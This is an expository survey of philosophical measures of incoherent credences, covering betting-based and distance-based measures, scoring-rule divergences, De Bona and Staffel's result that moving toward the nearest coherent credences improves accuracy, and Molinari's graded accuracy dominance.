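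For a credence of x in A given E, the difference in the sum becomes p(A and E) − x·p(E), where p is a coherent probability function. This is the buyer's expected gain under p from a $1 bet on A at price x that is cancelled if E is false. De Bona and Finger proved that the smallest total of these differences equals the largest guaranteed loss when each stake is at most 1, including stakes on bets that end up cancelled.

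### A theorem about conflicting parts

De Bona and Finger also proved a result that bears on Zynda's ordering. It concerns three of the conditions that Thimm proposed for a measure of inconsistency. First, the measure should be zero exactly when the statements are consistent. Second, small changes in the probabilities should produce only small changes in the measure. Third, deleting a statement that belongs to no minimal conflict should leave the measure unchanged, a condition called independence. A minimal conflict is a set of conflicting statements that becomes consistent when any one of them is removed.

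Thimm's paper lists all three properties for its own measure, but no measure can have them all. In the medical example, the only minimal conflict is between the 60% and 50% figures. The 80% limit on fever is compatible with either figure alone, so by independence it should not affect the measure. Suppose the experts gradually lower the 60% figure to 50%. As long as it is above 50%, the two figures total more than 100% and the limit still belongs to no minimal conflict. The measure must therefore shrink towards zero, as it would without the limit. But when both figures are 50%, they imply that every patient has fever, which conflicts with the 80% limit, so the measure must jump to a value clearly above zero.

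Independence is the condition to give up. The absolute distance in the original example is 0.3 with the limit on fever and 0.1 without it, and the larger number is right because fixing the first two figures would not have been enough to restore coherence. De Bona and Finger replaced independence with a weaker condition. Under it, a statement is irrelevant only if it would play no part in a conflict even after the experts relaxed their figures. The example also shows why a list of coherent and incoherent parts is a poor guide to how much an agent has to change, because some conflicts become visible only after the agent repairs others.

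### Overall incoherence and the swamping problem

In 2015 the philosopher Julia Staffel looked for a measure of overall incoherence that reflects mistakes anywhere in an agent's credences. She considered Zynda's ordering, the betting measures and the distance measures. Her main objection to the neutral/sum measure was the swamping problem, which is that it reflects only the agent's worst mistake.

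Suppose an agent has credence 0.6 in p, 0.5 in not-p and 0.9 in a tautology, a proposition true in every possible world. An opponent can sell the agent $1 tickets on p and not-p for a profit of 10 cents on stakes of $2, a rate of 0.05. The opponent can also buy a $1 ticket on the tautology for 90 cents, for a profit of 10 cents on a stake of $1, a rate of 0.1. Making all three bets yields 20 cents on stakes of $3, a rate of about 0.067. Merging two books adds the agent's losses and adds the stakes, so the combined rate always falls between the two separate rates. The opponent does best to bet only on the tautology, so neutral/sum is 0.1.

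Now the agent revises the credences in p and not-p to 0.55 and 0.45. Neutral/sum stays at 0.1 even though the agent has corrected a mistake. Neutral/max falls from 0.2 to 0.1, because when each stake has its own limit, the opponent has no reason to leave out any profitable bet.

Neutral/sum can also rank two agents in the wrong order. Suppose one agent's only mistake is a credence of 0.9 in a tautology, while another considers twenty unrelated yes-or-no questions and has credence 0.59 in both answers to each. Neutral/sum is 0.1 for the first agent and 0.09 for the second, whereas neutral/max is 0.1 for the first and 3.6 for the second. De Bona and Staffel point out that an agent with credence 0 in one tautology has a neutral/sum of 1 regardless of what else they believe.

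Staffel (2019), in *Unsettled Thoughts*, a book about degrees of rationality, places these considerations in a wider account of what a measure of approximation should do. It should be quantitative, for the reason conceded in Zynda's footnote. It should respond to incoherence wherever it occurs, which favours limiting each stake over limiting their total. It should work for credences in tautologies and contradictions, which favours dividing by stakes over dividing by the money that one side can lose. And reducing it should bring the agent more of some good that only coherent credences secure fully, so Staffel first identifies such a good and then looks for a distance that meets this condition. For safety from guaranteed betting losses, she chooses absolute distance, which is neutral/max. *Settling the Unsettled*, a review of the book, accepts her case for quantitative measures and lists the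 same four distances as above.

Neutral/sum has its own advantages. Neutral/max grows with the number of opinions an agent has, so someone with credences of 0.5 and 0.501 in the two answers to each of a thousand unrelated questions has a neutral/max of 1, higher than the 0.8 of someone whose only opinions are 0.9 in q and 0.9 in not-q. Neutral/sum is 0.0005 for the first person and 0.4 for the second, which matches the ordinary judgement that the second is more confused. Neutral/sum also has a simple meaning: it is the most the agent must be prepared to change any one credence to become coherent.

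These features are useful for comparing sets of questions of different sizes. *Dutch Books for Language Models* elicited an AI model's probabilities for the next day's returns on two stocks. When the separate questions about each stock were combined, the neutral/sum of the set was the larger of the two individual values, so asking about a second stock did not add its errors to the first's. Adding questions about both stocks together raised its average by 0.0024, which reflects inconsistencies involving the new answers. An absolute distance would have mixed this increase with the sum of the errors on the separate questions.

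A compromise is to average the differences. *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence* uses a weighted average of the absolute differences, with weights that sum to 1, which amounts to giving each stake its own limit. An average doesn't grow with the number of opinions, but adding coherent opinions lowers it. A credence of 0.9 in a tautology gives an average of 0.1 on its own and 0.001 alongside 99 credences that need no change. None of these problems affects a comparison of one agent's credences in a fixed set of propositions before and after a repair. Staffel had that comparison in mind, and neutral/max is the better of the two betting measures for it.

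### Distances from scoring rules

Anyone who values coherence for the sake of accuracy needs a different kind of distance, and every strictly proper scoring rule generates one. The divergence of a credence x in a proposition from a coherent credence p is the expected penalty for x minus the expected penalty for p, both calculated using p. It is zero when x = p and, by strict propriety, positive otherwise. Adding the divergences for all the propositions gives a divergence between credence functions, and a credence function's degree of incoherence can be measured by its smallest divergence from any coherent one.

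The Brier score generates the divergence (p − x)², which is squared distance. This is why moving from 0.6 to 0.65 in the earlier example raised the expected penalty by 0.05² = 0.0025. The logarithmic score, another common rule, gives a penalty of −ln x if the proposition is true and −ln(1 − x) if it is false. It generates the Kullback-Leibler divergence.

The coherent credences nearest to 0.5 and 0.6 depend on the scoring rule. The logarithmic score gives a degree of incoherence of about 0.0102 and makes the nearest coherent credences 0.4495 and 0.5505. A third strictly proper rule penalizes a credence of x by x − 1 − ln x if the proposition is true and by x if it is false. Its nearest coherent credences are 0.4545 and 0.5455. The familiar shortcut of dividing both credences by their total of 1.1 gives the same result, so it is the best repair under this rule and slightly off under the others.

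No strictly proper rule generates absolute distance, as De Bona and Staffel note. The expected penalty for x is a straight-line function of p. Subtracting the divergence of y from that of x, with the same p in both, cancels the expected penalty for p, so the result must also be a straight line in p. For squared distance, (p − x)² − (p − y)² is a straight line. For absolute distance with x = 0.5 and y = 0.6, the result is −0.1 whenever p is below 0.5 and 0.1 whenever p is above 0.6, so it is not a straight line. The same calculation rules out largest-difference distance, which is also |p − x| for two coherent pairs of credences in q and not-q. So no proper scoring rule generates either of the betting measures.

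### Whether one measure is the right one

All four distances classify the same credences as coherent, but they can rank almost any two sets of credences that are about equally incoherent in different orders. The table shows the distance to the nearest coherent credences in six cases.

| Credences | Absolute | Squared | Largest difference | Kullback-Leibler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 in p, 0.5 in not-p, 0.9 in a tautology | 0.2 | 0.015 | 0.1 | 0.116 |
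| The same after repairing p and not-p | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.105 |
| 0.7 in one tautology | 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.3 | 0.357 |
| 0.9 in each of four tautologies | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.1 | 0.421 |
| 0.1 in each value of a digit of pi | 1.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 3.251 |
| 0 in each value of a digit of pi | 1 | 1 | 1 | infinite |

The first two rows show that the swamping problem counts against only largest-difference distance. The other three measures fall when the agent repairs the credences in p and not-p, so the problem gives no reason to prefer absolute distance to squared distance. In the next two rows, one large mistake is worse than four small ones on two of the four measures, but not on the other two.

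The last two rows are awkward for absolute distance. A reasoner who gives 0.1 to each of the ten values of an uncomputed digit seems more sensible than one who is certain that every value is wrong, yet the first reasoner's absolute distance is almost twice as high. Only one value of the digit is logically possible, so the distance to coherence here is the distance to the truth, and an absolute penalty favors extreme credences. Accuracy theorists excluded the absolute penalty as a scoring rule for this reason. Staffel preferred neutral/max to the escrow-based measures partly because it can handle credences in logical truths. It gives them a finite score that changes smoothly, but its ranking is doubtful when the agent is uncertain about many of them at once. Kullback-Leibler divergence has the opposite problem. A single credence of 0 in a truth makes it infinite, so no other mistake or repair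 makes any difference, which is the most severe form of swamping.

An appeal to accuracy does not settle the choice of distance or divergence. *How should we measure accuracy in epistemology?* (2014) distinguishes two accounts of accuracy. On one, accuracy is closeness to the truth values. On the other, it depends partly on closeness to perfectly calibrated credences, which match how often such propositions are true. Both accounts need a distance or divergence before they can assign scores.

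For a single credence, requiring the divergence to be the same in both directions would leave only squared distance and its multiples among the divergences that come from strictly proper rules. For fixed x, any divergence from a strictly proper rule is a function of p that doesn't depend on x, plus a straight line in p. If the divergence is symmetric, the same holds with p and x exchanged. Subtracting the function of p and the matching function of x leaves an expression of the form a + b(p + x) + e·p·x. Since the divergence is zero at x = p, the function must be quadratic, and the divergence reduces to a multiple of (p − x)². But it is hard to see why the divergence should be symmetric. One credence function is the standard and the other is being assessed, so the expected penalty means something different when they are exchanged.

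This leaves Staffel's method, which allows more than one suitable measure. A measure suits a purpose if reducing incoherence on that measure brings more of the relevant good, and safety from betting losses and accuracy lead to different measures. De Bona and Staffel's *Graded Incoherence for Accuracy-Firsters* (2017) also uses this connection to criticize measures. It examines which measures of incoherence fit with which measures of inaccuracy, and argues that a mismatch can count against a particular measure. Under that test, a proposed distance has to be justified by what happens to an agent who reduces it.

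## Why moving toward the nearest coherent credences always improves accuracy

In *Graded Incoherence for Accuracy-Firsters*, De Bona and Staffel answer half of Staffel's question about which distances are worth reducing. Accuracy-firsters are philosophers who hold that accuracy is the only basic value credences have. De Bona and Staffel prove that if an agent moves straight toward the nearest coherent credences, every step makes the agent's credences less incoherent and more accurate in every possible world. The standard accuracy theorem supports only becoming fully coherent, but this result also covers an agent who stops a tenth of the way.

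### The theorem

Let S(c, w) be the inaccuracy of credence function c in world w. The theorem places four conditions on S:

- It is additive, meaning that it adds up a separate penalty for each proposition.
- It is continuous.
- It is strictly proper.
- It is convex. The penalty for a credence halfway between two others is never more than the average of their penalties, and the same goes for any other weighted average.

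As before, the divergence d(c, p) of c from a coherent credence function p is the amount by which p expects c to be less accurate than p itself. The degree of incoherence I(c) is the smallest such divergence, and c* is the coherent credence function that attains it. For any fraction λ above 0 and up to 1, let

c_λ = (1 − λ)c + λc*

be the point that lies a fraction λ of the way from c to c*. If c is incoherent, then I(c_λ) is smaller than I(c), and S(c_λ, w) is smaller than S(c, w) in every world w.

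### Proof for the Brier score

The Brier score of c in world w is the squared straight-line distance between the points c and w. The set of coherent credences contains the line segment between any two of its points, because averaging two weighted averages of worlds gives another weighted average of worlds.

The line from c* to c and the line from c* to any world w meet at an angle of at least 90 degrees. If the angle were smaller, a small move from c* toward w would stay inside the coherent region and end closer to c, so c* would not be the nearest coherent point.

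The rest is the law of cosines. Let D be the squared distance from c to c*, and let B be the sum of (c_i − c*_i)(c*_i − w_i) over all propositions. Then

S(c, w) = D + S(c*, w) + 2B,

and B is never negative, because the angle is at least 90 degrees. The point c_λ lies on the same line at (1 − λ) times the distance, so

S(c_λ, w) = (1 − λ)²D + S(c*, w) + 2(1 − λ)B.

Subtracting gives the agent's gain in accuracy, λ(2 − λ)D + 2λB. D is positive because c is incoherent, so the gain is positive whichever world is actual. The squared distance from c_λ to c* is (1 − λ)²D, so the degree of incoherence also falls.

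For credences of 0.5 in q and 0.6 in not-q, D is 0.005. B is zero in both worlds because the path to the nearest coherent credences meets the line of coherent credences at a right angle.

| Credences in q and not-q | Degree of incoherence | Brier score if q is true | Brier score if q is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.6 | 0.005 | 0.61 | 0.41 |
| 0.475 and 0.575 | 0.00125 | 0.60625 | 0.40625 |
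| 0.45 and 0.55 | 0 | 0.605 | 0.405 |

Moving halfway to the nearest coherent credences achieves three quarters of the total gain in accuracy, since λ(2 − λ) is 0.75 when λ is 0.5. The early steps improve accuracy the most, which helps an agent who cannot become fully coherent.

B matters when the nearest coherent point is on the edge of the coherent region. Suppose an agent has credences of 0.9, 0.9 and 0 in three propositions, exactly one of which is true. The nearest coherent credences are 0.5, 0.5 and 0. If one of the first two propositions is true, moving to these credences lowers the Brier score from 0.82 to 0.5, a gain of exactly D, or 0.32. If the third is true, the score falls further, from 2.62 to 1.5, because the agent has lowered its credence in two false propositions.

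### Other ways to gain accuracy for certain

Moving straight toward the nearest coherent credences is not the only way to improve accuracy in both worlds, but the range of other directions that work is narrow for nearly coherent agents. From credences of 0.5 in q and 0.6 in not-q, a small step helps in both worlds only if the agent lowers both credences, and lowers the one in not-q by between 0.83 and 1.25 times as much as the one in q. An agent who lowers only the credence in not-q therefore risks becoming less accurate if q is false, although someone who knows that q is the outcome of a fair coin may have a good reason to take that risk. Among the coherent pairs, only those with a credence in q between about 0.448 and 0.453 are more accurate than the original pair in both worlds.

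Agents who are further from coherence have more ways to become more accurate in every world. Credences of 0.9 in both q and not-q have a Brier score of 0.82 in each world. The straight path to the nearest coherent credences, 0.5 and 0.5, passes through 0.7 and 0.7. But 0.5 in q and 0.6 in not-q also dominate the original credences, with scores of 0.61 if q is true and 0.41 if it is false. So an agent can have a good reason to move from 0.9 and 0.9 to 0.5 and 0.6, even though the new credences are still incoherent and lie off the path.

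The digit of pi shows how little practical help the theorem may give. A reasoner with credence 0.1 in each of the ten possible values has a Brier score of 0.9. Halfway along the path, the credences are 0.55 in the correct value and 0.05 in each of the others, and the score is 0.225. Every step improves accuracy, as the theorem guarantees, but the reasoner would already have to know the correct digit to know which way to move.

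### What the general proof needs

Other scoring rules have no right angles to appeal to, but an inequality does the same work. For every world w,

S(c, w) − S(c*, w) ≥ d(c, c*).

The nearest coherent credences are more accurate than the agent's own by at least the agent's degree of incoherence, whatever happens. Predd and colleagues prove the standard theorem using Bregman divergences, the family that includes the ones used here. The inequality also has a short direct proof.

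Take a coherent point slightly closer to w than c* is, p_t = (1 − t)c* + t·w, where t is small. Its expectations are a mixture, with weight 1 − t on what c* expects and weight t on what happens in w. So d(c, p_t), the advantage over c that p_t expects to have, is (1 − t) times the advantage that c* expects p_t to have, plus t times the actual advantage in w. By strict propriety, c* does not expect p_t to do better than c*, so the advantage that c* expects p_t to have is at most d(c, c*). And d(c, p_t) is at least d(c, c*), because c* is the nearest coherent point. Putting these together,

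d(c, c*) ≤ (1 − t)·d(c, c*) + t·[S(c, w) − S(p_t, w)],

which simplifies to S(c, w) − S(p_t, w) ≥ d(c, c*). As t shrinks to zero, p_t approaches c*, and by continuity its score approaches the score of c*.

Because the score is convex, moving only part of the way to c* also improves accuracy. The score of c_λ in any world w is at most (1 − λ)S(c, w) + λS(c*, w), so the agent gains at least λ·d(c, c*). Averaging the same inequality over worlds, weighted by their probabilities under c*, shows that d(c_λ, c*) is at most (1 − λ)·d(c, c*), so the degree of incoherence also falls.

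Continuity guarantees that a nearest coherent point exists and allows the last step from p_t to c*. Strict propriety makes d(c, c*) positive. Additivity makes p's credences in the agent's own propositions enough to calculate the penalty p expects, even if the agent has no opinion about any others. The complete repair doesn't need convexity.

Hess and Levine prove that the nearest coherent point is unique if the measure of distance is strictly convex in the coherent credences, as these divergences are, and at least one coherent credence function is a finite distance away. Under the logarithmic score, every coherent credence function is infinitely far from an agent with credence 0 in a tautology, so the theorem does not identify a particular path for that agent.

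### Less incoherent but less accurate

Suppose an agent changes credences of 0.5 in q and 0.6 in not-q to 0.1 and 0.92. Their total falls from 1.1 to 1.02, and their squared distance from coherence falls from 0.005 to 0.0002, so by this measure they are 25 times less incoherent. But the change is a large gamble on q being false, because the Brier score improves from 0.41 to 0.0164 if q is false and worsens from 0.61 to 1.6564 if q is true.

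The theorem therefore compares an agent with the same agent further along the path, and can't be used to compare two people with different opinions. De Bona and Staffel's working example shows the difference. According to Babic, in *Approximate Coherentism and Luck*, it concerns two people, Clara and Jane, with credences in the three cells of a partition. Clara's credences add up to more than 1 and Jane's to less.

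Under the Brier score, each woman should change all three of her credences by the same amount, Clara downwards and Jane upwards. If her credences total t, each one changes by (1 − t)/3. As long as none of Clara's credences drops below zero, making this full change lowers either woman's Brier score by exactly (t − 1)²/3, whichever cell is true, so the woman whose total is further from 1 gains more. These gains don't determine which woman is more accurate, since that depends on which cell is true and how much credence each gave it. Babic describes De Bona and Staffel as having shown that, of two incoherent credence functions, the one closer to coherence guarantees improvements in accuracy. This is true when both lie on the same path to the nearest coherent credences, but not for every pair.

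If one credence function is more accurate than another in every world, it is also less incoherent, as long as the same scoring rule measures both accuracy and incoherence. Suppose b is more accurate than a in every world, and let a* and b* be the coherent credences nearest to a and b. By the inequality above, b* is more accurate than b by at least I(b) in every world, so it is more accurate than a by more than I(b). By strict propriety, the expected accuracy of a* is at least that of b* when both expectations are calculated using a*. So the expected accuracy of a*, calculated the same way, exceeds that of a by more than I(b). This difference equals I(a), so I(a) is greater than I(b).

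De Bona and Staffel say that the claim that it is better to be more accurate is compatible with, but not equivalent to, the claim that it is better to be less incoherent. When the measures of accuracy and incoherence match, a change that is certain to improve accuracy never increases incoherence, but a change that reduces incoherence may still reduce accuracy.

### When the measures do not match

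An example in Pettigrew's (2017) *Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree* shows what can go wrong when incoherence and inaccuracy are measured with different scoring rules. Two influenza experts, Amira and Benito, have opinions about whether the next flu pandemic will occur in 2019. Amira has credence 0.5 that it will and 0.1 that it will not, and Benito has 0.2 and 0.6. Pettigrew repairs these credences in two ways. Under squared distance, the nearest coherent credences come from adding the same amount to each credence, which gives Amira 0.7 and 0.3. Under a generalised Kullback-Leibler divergence, they come from dividing each credence by the total, which gives her 0.83 and 0.17. This divergence comes from the x − 1 − ln x rule described earlier, listed in the table as the rescaling rule.

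| Amira's credences | Brier score, pandemic in 2019 | Brier score, no pandemic in 2019 | Rescaling rule, pandemic in 2019 | Rescaling rule, no pandemic in 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original: 0.5, 0.1 | 0.26 | 1.06 | 0.293 | 1.903 |
| Equal shift: 0.7, 0.3 | 0.18 | 0.98 | 0.357 | 1.204 |
| Rescaled: 0.83, 0.17 | 0.056 | 1.389 | 0.182 | 1.792 |

Each repair is sure to improve accuracy by its own scoring rule but may reduce it by the other. Rescaling makes Amira much less accurate by the Brier score if the pandemic does not come in 2019. The equal shift makes her less accurate by the rescaling rule if the pandemic does come. Rescaling can also make Benito less accurate by the Brier score, since it takes him to 0.25 and 0.75, which raises his score from 1 to 1.125 if the pandemic comes.

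The gap is smaller for nearly coherent agents, but it remains. Rescaling 0.5 and 0.6 raises the Brier score from 0.41 to about 0.413 if q is false. The nearest credences under the logarithmic score, 0.4495 and 0.5505, happen to fall within the narrow range that dominates the original pair under the Brier score, so mixing the two scores does no harm here.

Some mismatches are worse, because one set of credences can be certain to be more accurate than another and still count as more incoherent. If we measure accuracy by the Brier score and incoherence by absolute distance from coherence, the reasoner who gives credence 0.1 to each value of the digit of pi is more accurate, in the only possible world, than one who gives 0 to each, but also more incoherent.

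De Bona and Staffel use such clashes to argue against particular measures of inaccuracy or incoherence. A clash alone doesn't show which measure to give up, so they also need an independent reason to trust one of them. In the digit example, the even spread seems more sensible, so absolute distance is the measure to drop when accuracy is the goal.

### The cost of convexity

Philosophers disagree about whether every reasonable measure of inaccuracy is convex. Under a convex rule, each further step toward the truth is worth no more than the one before it. The Brier and logarithmic scores have this property. The spherical score, another well-known strictly proper rule, does not. Its penalty for credence x in a truth is

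1 − x/√(x² + (1 − x)²),

and its penalty for a falsehood is the same formula with x and 1 − x exchanged. An agent who is certain of a falsehood gains less from the first step away from certainty than from the next.

Suppose an agent has credence 0.3 in q and 1 in not-q. Under the spherical score, the nearest coherent credences are about 0.18 and 0.82. If q is true, moving all the way to them lowers the penalty from 1.6061 to 1.5716. But moving only a tenth of the way raises it slightly, to 1.6067, because lowering the credence in q, which is true, adds more to the penalty than lowering the credence in not-q removes. The penalty does not fall below its starting value until the agent has moved about a quarter of the way.

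Without convexity, the standard theorem still holds, and by continuity stopping near the end of the path still improves accuracy, but stopping early may not. The early steps matter most to someone who can only partly repair their incoherence.

Whether convexity has to be assumed separately depends on how one argues for a measure of inaccuracy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* surveys several sets of conditions for such measures. Two of them, one by Leitgeb and Pettigrew and one by D'Agostino and Sinigaglia, single out the Brier score, which is convex and additive, so the theorem follows from either set without a further assumption. Another, by Williams and Pettigrew, allows every additive, continuous and strictly proper rule. These include the spherical score, which is not convex, so the theorem then requires convexity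 as a separate assumption.

### The cost of additivity

An additive score evaluates each credence separately and adds the results. It can't include an extra penalty for giving more credence to a false answer than to the true one, because that depends on two credences at once. Someone who thinks such patterns matter to accuracy has a reason to reject additivity.

A mild relaxation gives some propositions more weight than others. Kelley (2022), in *On Accuracy and Coherence with Infinite Opinion Sets*, allows this because some propositions may be more important to know. The theorem still holds, but the nearest coherent credences change. If accuracy about not-q counts four times as much as accuracy about q, an agent with credences of 0.5 in q and 0.6 in not-q should move to 0.42 and 0.58, changing the credence in not-q less. This move is not certain to improve accuracy by the ordinary Brier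 score, which worsens from 0.61 to 0.673 if q is true. Two people who agree on the scoring rule but weight the propositions differently can therefore disagree about which changes are certain to improve accuracy.

Pettigrew's *Accuracy-First Epistemology without Additivity* (2022) and a proof by Michael Nielsen do not assume that inaccuracy is a sum of penalties, yet still find a coherent credence function that dominates each incoherent one. This is probably possible because the short proof above used additivity only to calculate expected penalties from the agent's own propositions. If the agent has a credence in every proposition that can be built from the possible worlds, a coherent credence function fixes the probability of each world, and so the expected value of any score. Convexity then extends the result to partial steps as before.

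The other conditions can be weaker too. The argument needs continuity only among coherent credence functions, since p_t and c* are both coherent. *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules* states the condition in this form and investigates the weakest assumption that guarantees domination. It also notes that Nielsen's proof covers "quasi-proper" rules, under which a coherent credence function must have a better expected score, by its own lights, than every incoherent one, but may tie with another coherent one.

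### Infinitely many propositions

Most proofs of domination assume that the agent has opinions about finitely many propositions. Kelley extends the result to countably infinite sets, whose members can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, provided that the penalties and their weights are bounded. For every incoherent credence function on such a set, some coherent one is at least as accurate in every world and more accurate in at least one. If the incoherent function's total penalty is finite in every world, some coherent function is more accurate in every world.

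The other half of the standard theorem fails, because some coherent credences are dominated. In one of Kelley's examples, an agent has credence 1/√(N + 1) that an unknown whole number is at least N, for N = 0, 1, 2 and so on. These credences are coherent. But whatever the number is, infinitely many of the propositions are false, and the squared credences in them, 1/(N + 1), add up to an infinite penalty. A second agent, who is certain that the number is 7, is wrong about only finitely many of the propositions, even if the number is really 7,000. The second agent's penalty is therefore finite in every world, so the second agent's credences dominate the first's.

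Weights can prevent this. Kelley cites a result by Sean Walsh that uses the Brier score with weights that halve from each proposition to the next, which keeps the total penalty finite. Under this score, every incoherent credence function is dominated by some coherent one, and nothing dominates a coherent one. The geometrical proof also works, because a nearest coherent point still exists and the angle there is still at least 90 degrees. Every step along the path therefore improves accuracy even for an agent with infinitely many opinions. The drawback is that the order in which the propositions are numbered affects how much each one counts, and therefore where the path leads.

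## Whether less incoherent credences are better in general

In *Unsettled Thoughts*, Staffel claims that less irrational credences are "generally more accurate". The theorem about the path to the nearest coherent credences supports only a much weaker claim, because the credences of two people with different opinions rarely lie on the same path. Molinari (2024) makes this point in *An accuracy characterisation of approximate coherence* (*Synthese*) and works out what the general claim would require.

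### Weak and strong graded probabilism

Molinari distinguishes two ways of extending probabilism to incoherent agents:

- Weak Graded Probabilism: an agent is epistemically better than another (better as far as their credences go) if their credences are less incoherent and lie on the direct path from the other agent's credences to the nearest coherent ones.
- Strong Graded Probabilism: if two agents have opinions about the same propositions, the less incoherent one is in some sense epistemically better, wherever their credences lie.

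De Bona and Staffel's theorem establishes the weak claim for accuracy-firsters who accept its conditions. Molinari doubts that this fully answers the objection that coherence is irrelevant to people who never attain it. In Zynda's analogy, a machinist has a reason to make rounder parts because rounder parts generally work better. That reason would be weaker if there were merely some way of making each misshapen part rounder that also improved it.

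The weak claim also leaves out comparisons that seem obvious. Credences of 0.5 in q and 0.52 in not-q look much better than 0.3 and 1, and their squared distance from coherence is 0.0002, compared with 0.045. But the first pair is not on the path from the second, which leads to 0.15 and 0.85. The first pair also doesn't dominate the second, because if q is false, the first has a Brier score of 0.48 and the second 0.09. Finding more paths that guarantee a gain in accuracy would not help here. A general defence of approximate coherence therefore needs a sense of "better" that does not require more accuracy in every world.

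### Incoherence as forgone accuracy

Molinari looks for that sense in a new description of the degree of incoherence. The guaranteed gain of a rival to the agent's credence function c is its advantage in accuracy over c in the world where that advantage is smallest. The article's main result is that the largest guaranteed gain of any rival equals I(c), the degree of incoherence that the same scoring rule generates. So the degree of incoherence is the additional accuracy that the agent could have had for certain.

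If someone has credence 0.5 in q and 0.6 in not-q, the nearest coherent credences are 0.45 and 0.55, at a squared distance of 0.005. Moving to them improves the Brier score by 0.005 whether q is true or false. Any other credences guarantee a smaller improvement. For example, moving to 0.452 and 0.548 improves the score by about 0.0094 if q is true, but only about 0.0014 if q is false.

The proof for the Brier score has two parts. The first is that moving all the way from c to the nearest coherent credences c* improves the score by at least D, the squared distance between them, in every world. This follows from the law-of-cosines argument in the previous section.

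For the second half, recall that c* is a weighted average of worlds. Let V be the average squared distance from c* to the worlds, using those weights. For any credence function f, the average squared distance from f to the worlds is then |f − c*|² + V, because the cross terms cancel when the worlds average to c*. For the agent's own credences the same formula gives D + V. The average gain from switching to f is therefore

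D − |f − c*|²,

which is never more than D. The smallest of several gains cannot exceed their average, so no rival guarantees more than D, and only c* guarantees D itself.

The argument also works for other continuous, additive, strictly proper scoring rules if we replace the squared distance with the rule's divergence. Hess and Levine state the first half for such rules, including those with infinite penalties, and credit it to Predd and colleagues. Molinari assumes finite penalties. Unlike the theorem about partial steps, neither half requires the scoring rule to be convex. For example, under the spherical score, which is not convex, the agent with credence 0.3 in q and 1 in not-q gains about 0.034 in each world by moving all the way to the nearest coherent credences. This gain equals the agent's degree of incoherence under that score.

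Computer scientists who study prediction markets know the same equality as a result about a trader's guaranteed profit. In some of these markets, an automated market maker quotes prices and adjusts them as people trade. If it uses the Brier score, a trader can move the price of a $1 ticket on q from 0.5 to 0.45, and the price of one on not-q from 0.6 to 0.55, by selling a tenth of each ticket. Because the prices fall during the sale, the trader receives 10.5 cents, then pays out 10 cents whichever ticket wins, for a profit of half a cent, or 0.005 dollars. At fixed prices, as in a Dutch book, the same sale would have brought in 11 cents and made a profit of one cent. *Arbitrage-Free Combinatorial Market Making via Integer Programming* (2016) gives as a standard result that, in general, no trader can guarantee a profit larger than the divergence between the current prices and the nearest coherent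 ones, and that a trade that moves the prices there achieves this maximum.

The result also puts a lower bound on an agent's inaccuracy. If an agent has credence 0.9 in q and 0.9 in not-q, for example, other credences would score 0.32 lower whether or not q is true. Brier scores are never negative, so the agent's score must be at least 0.32 (it is 0.82). Reducing incoherence lowers this bound, but the score itself can still rise.

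### Graded Accuracy Dominance

Every comparison of incoherence is now also a comparison of forgone accuracy. To derive Strong Graded Probabilism from this, accuracy-firsters need a principle that Molinari calls Graded Accuracy Dominance. According to this principle, for a fixed measure of inaccuracy, one agent is in some sense epistemically better than another if the largest amount by which any rival dominates the first agent's credences is smaller than it is for the second. Given the usual assumptions of the accuracy argument, Graded Accuracy Dominance is true if and only if Strong Graded Probabilism is. An agent who forgoes less guaranteed accuracy than another without being better in any sense is also less incoherent without being better in any sense.

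The standard accuracy argument relies only on the idea that a rational agent does not hold credences when some alternative is certain to be more accurate. Graded Accuracy Dominance adds that how much more accurate the alternative is also matters. Molinari motivates it with a choice among four options whose value depends on which of two worlds is actual. The numbers below are an illustration that fits his description.

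| Option | Value in world 1 | Value in world 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 10 |
| Improved A | 90 | 100 |
| B | 99 | 0 |
| Improved B | 100 | 1 |

Improved A is better than A by 90 units in both worlds, and improved B is better than B by 1 unit in both. Neither A nor B dominates the other, but someone who picks A still seems a worse decision maker than someone who picks B. The natural explanation is that picking A gives up a guaranteed 90 units, while picking B gives up only 1. If giving up guaranteed value is a fault, giving up more of it seems a bigger fault.

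This step requires that amounts of value can be meaningfully compared across worlds, whereas ordinary dominance requires only a ranking of the options within each world. The requirement adds little to what accuracy-firsters already assume, because strict propriety involves expected penalties, and expectations make no sense without such comparisons.

The intuition about the four options is less secure than it looks, because B is also better than A on average if the two worlds are equally likely (49.5 against 5). Adding 800 units to A and improved A in world 2 leaves the forgone amounts at 90 units for A and 1 for B, but it raises A's average to 405, and most people would then consider B the foolish choice. Wasting less of what was certainly available no longer seems a good guide to who decided better.

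### What "in some sense better" means

The same thing happens with credences. Ruth has credence 0.8 that it will rain tomorrow and 0.3 that it will not. Omar's credences are 0.02 and 0.99. Ruth's degree of incoherence under the Brier score is 0.005 and Omar's is 0.00005, so Graded Accuracy Dominance ranks Omar as better in some sense. If it rains, Ruth's Brier score is 0.13 and Omar's is 1.9405, close to the worst possible score of 2.

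The principle holds in this case only on a narrow reading of "better". Ruth's score is the sum of 0.005, which she could have avoided whatever the weather, and 0.125, the score of her nearest coherent credences. The corresponding parts of Omar's score are 0.00005 and 1.94045. Each of them could have removed the first part by logic alone, but removing the second takes information about the weather. Omar is better in that his first part is smaller, which is compatible with his being a far worse forecaster.

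Probabilists already accept a judgement of this kind. If Omar lowered his credence in rain to 0.01, he would be fully coherent, and probabilists would count him as rational and Ruth as irrational, even though the change would have made him slightly less accurate. Anyone who objects to ranking Omar above Ruth by degrees should probably object to that verdict too. But accuracy-firsters who use this defence have to explain why a smaller guaranteed loss counts as epistemic merit in its own right. They value only accuracy, and Omar is not more accurate than Ruth. The weak claim avoids this problem because it ranks one agent above another only when the first is more accurate in every world.

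The ranking also depends on the scoring rule. Under the logarithmic score, a given excess or shortfall counts for more when the credences are extreme. Hess and Levine show that, for nearly coherent credences x in q and y in not-q, the degree of incoherence is approximately

(x + y − 1)² / [(1 − x + y)(1 + x − y)].

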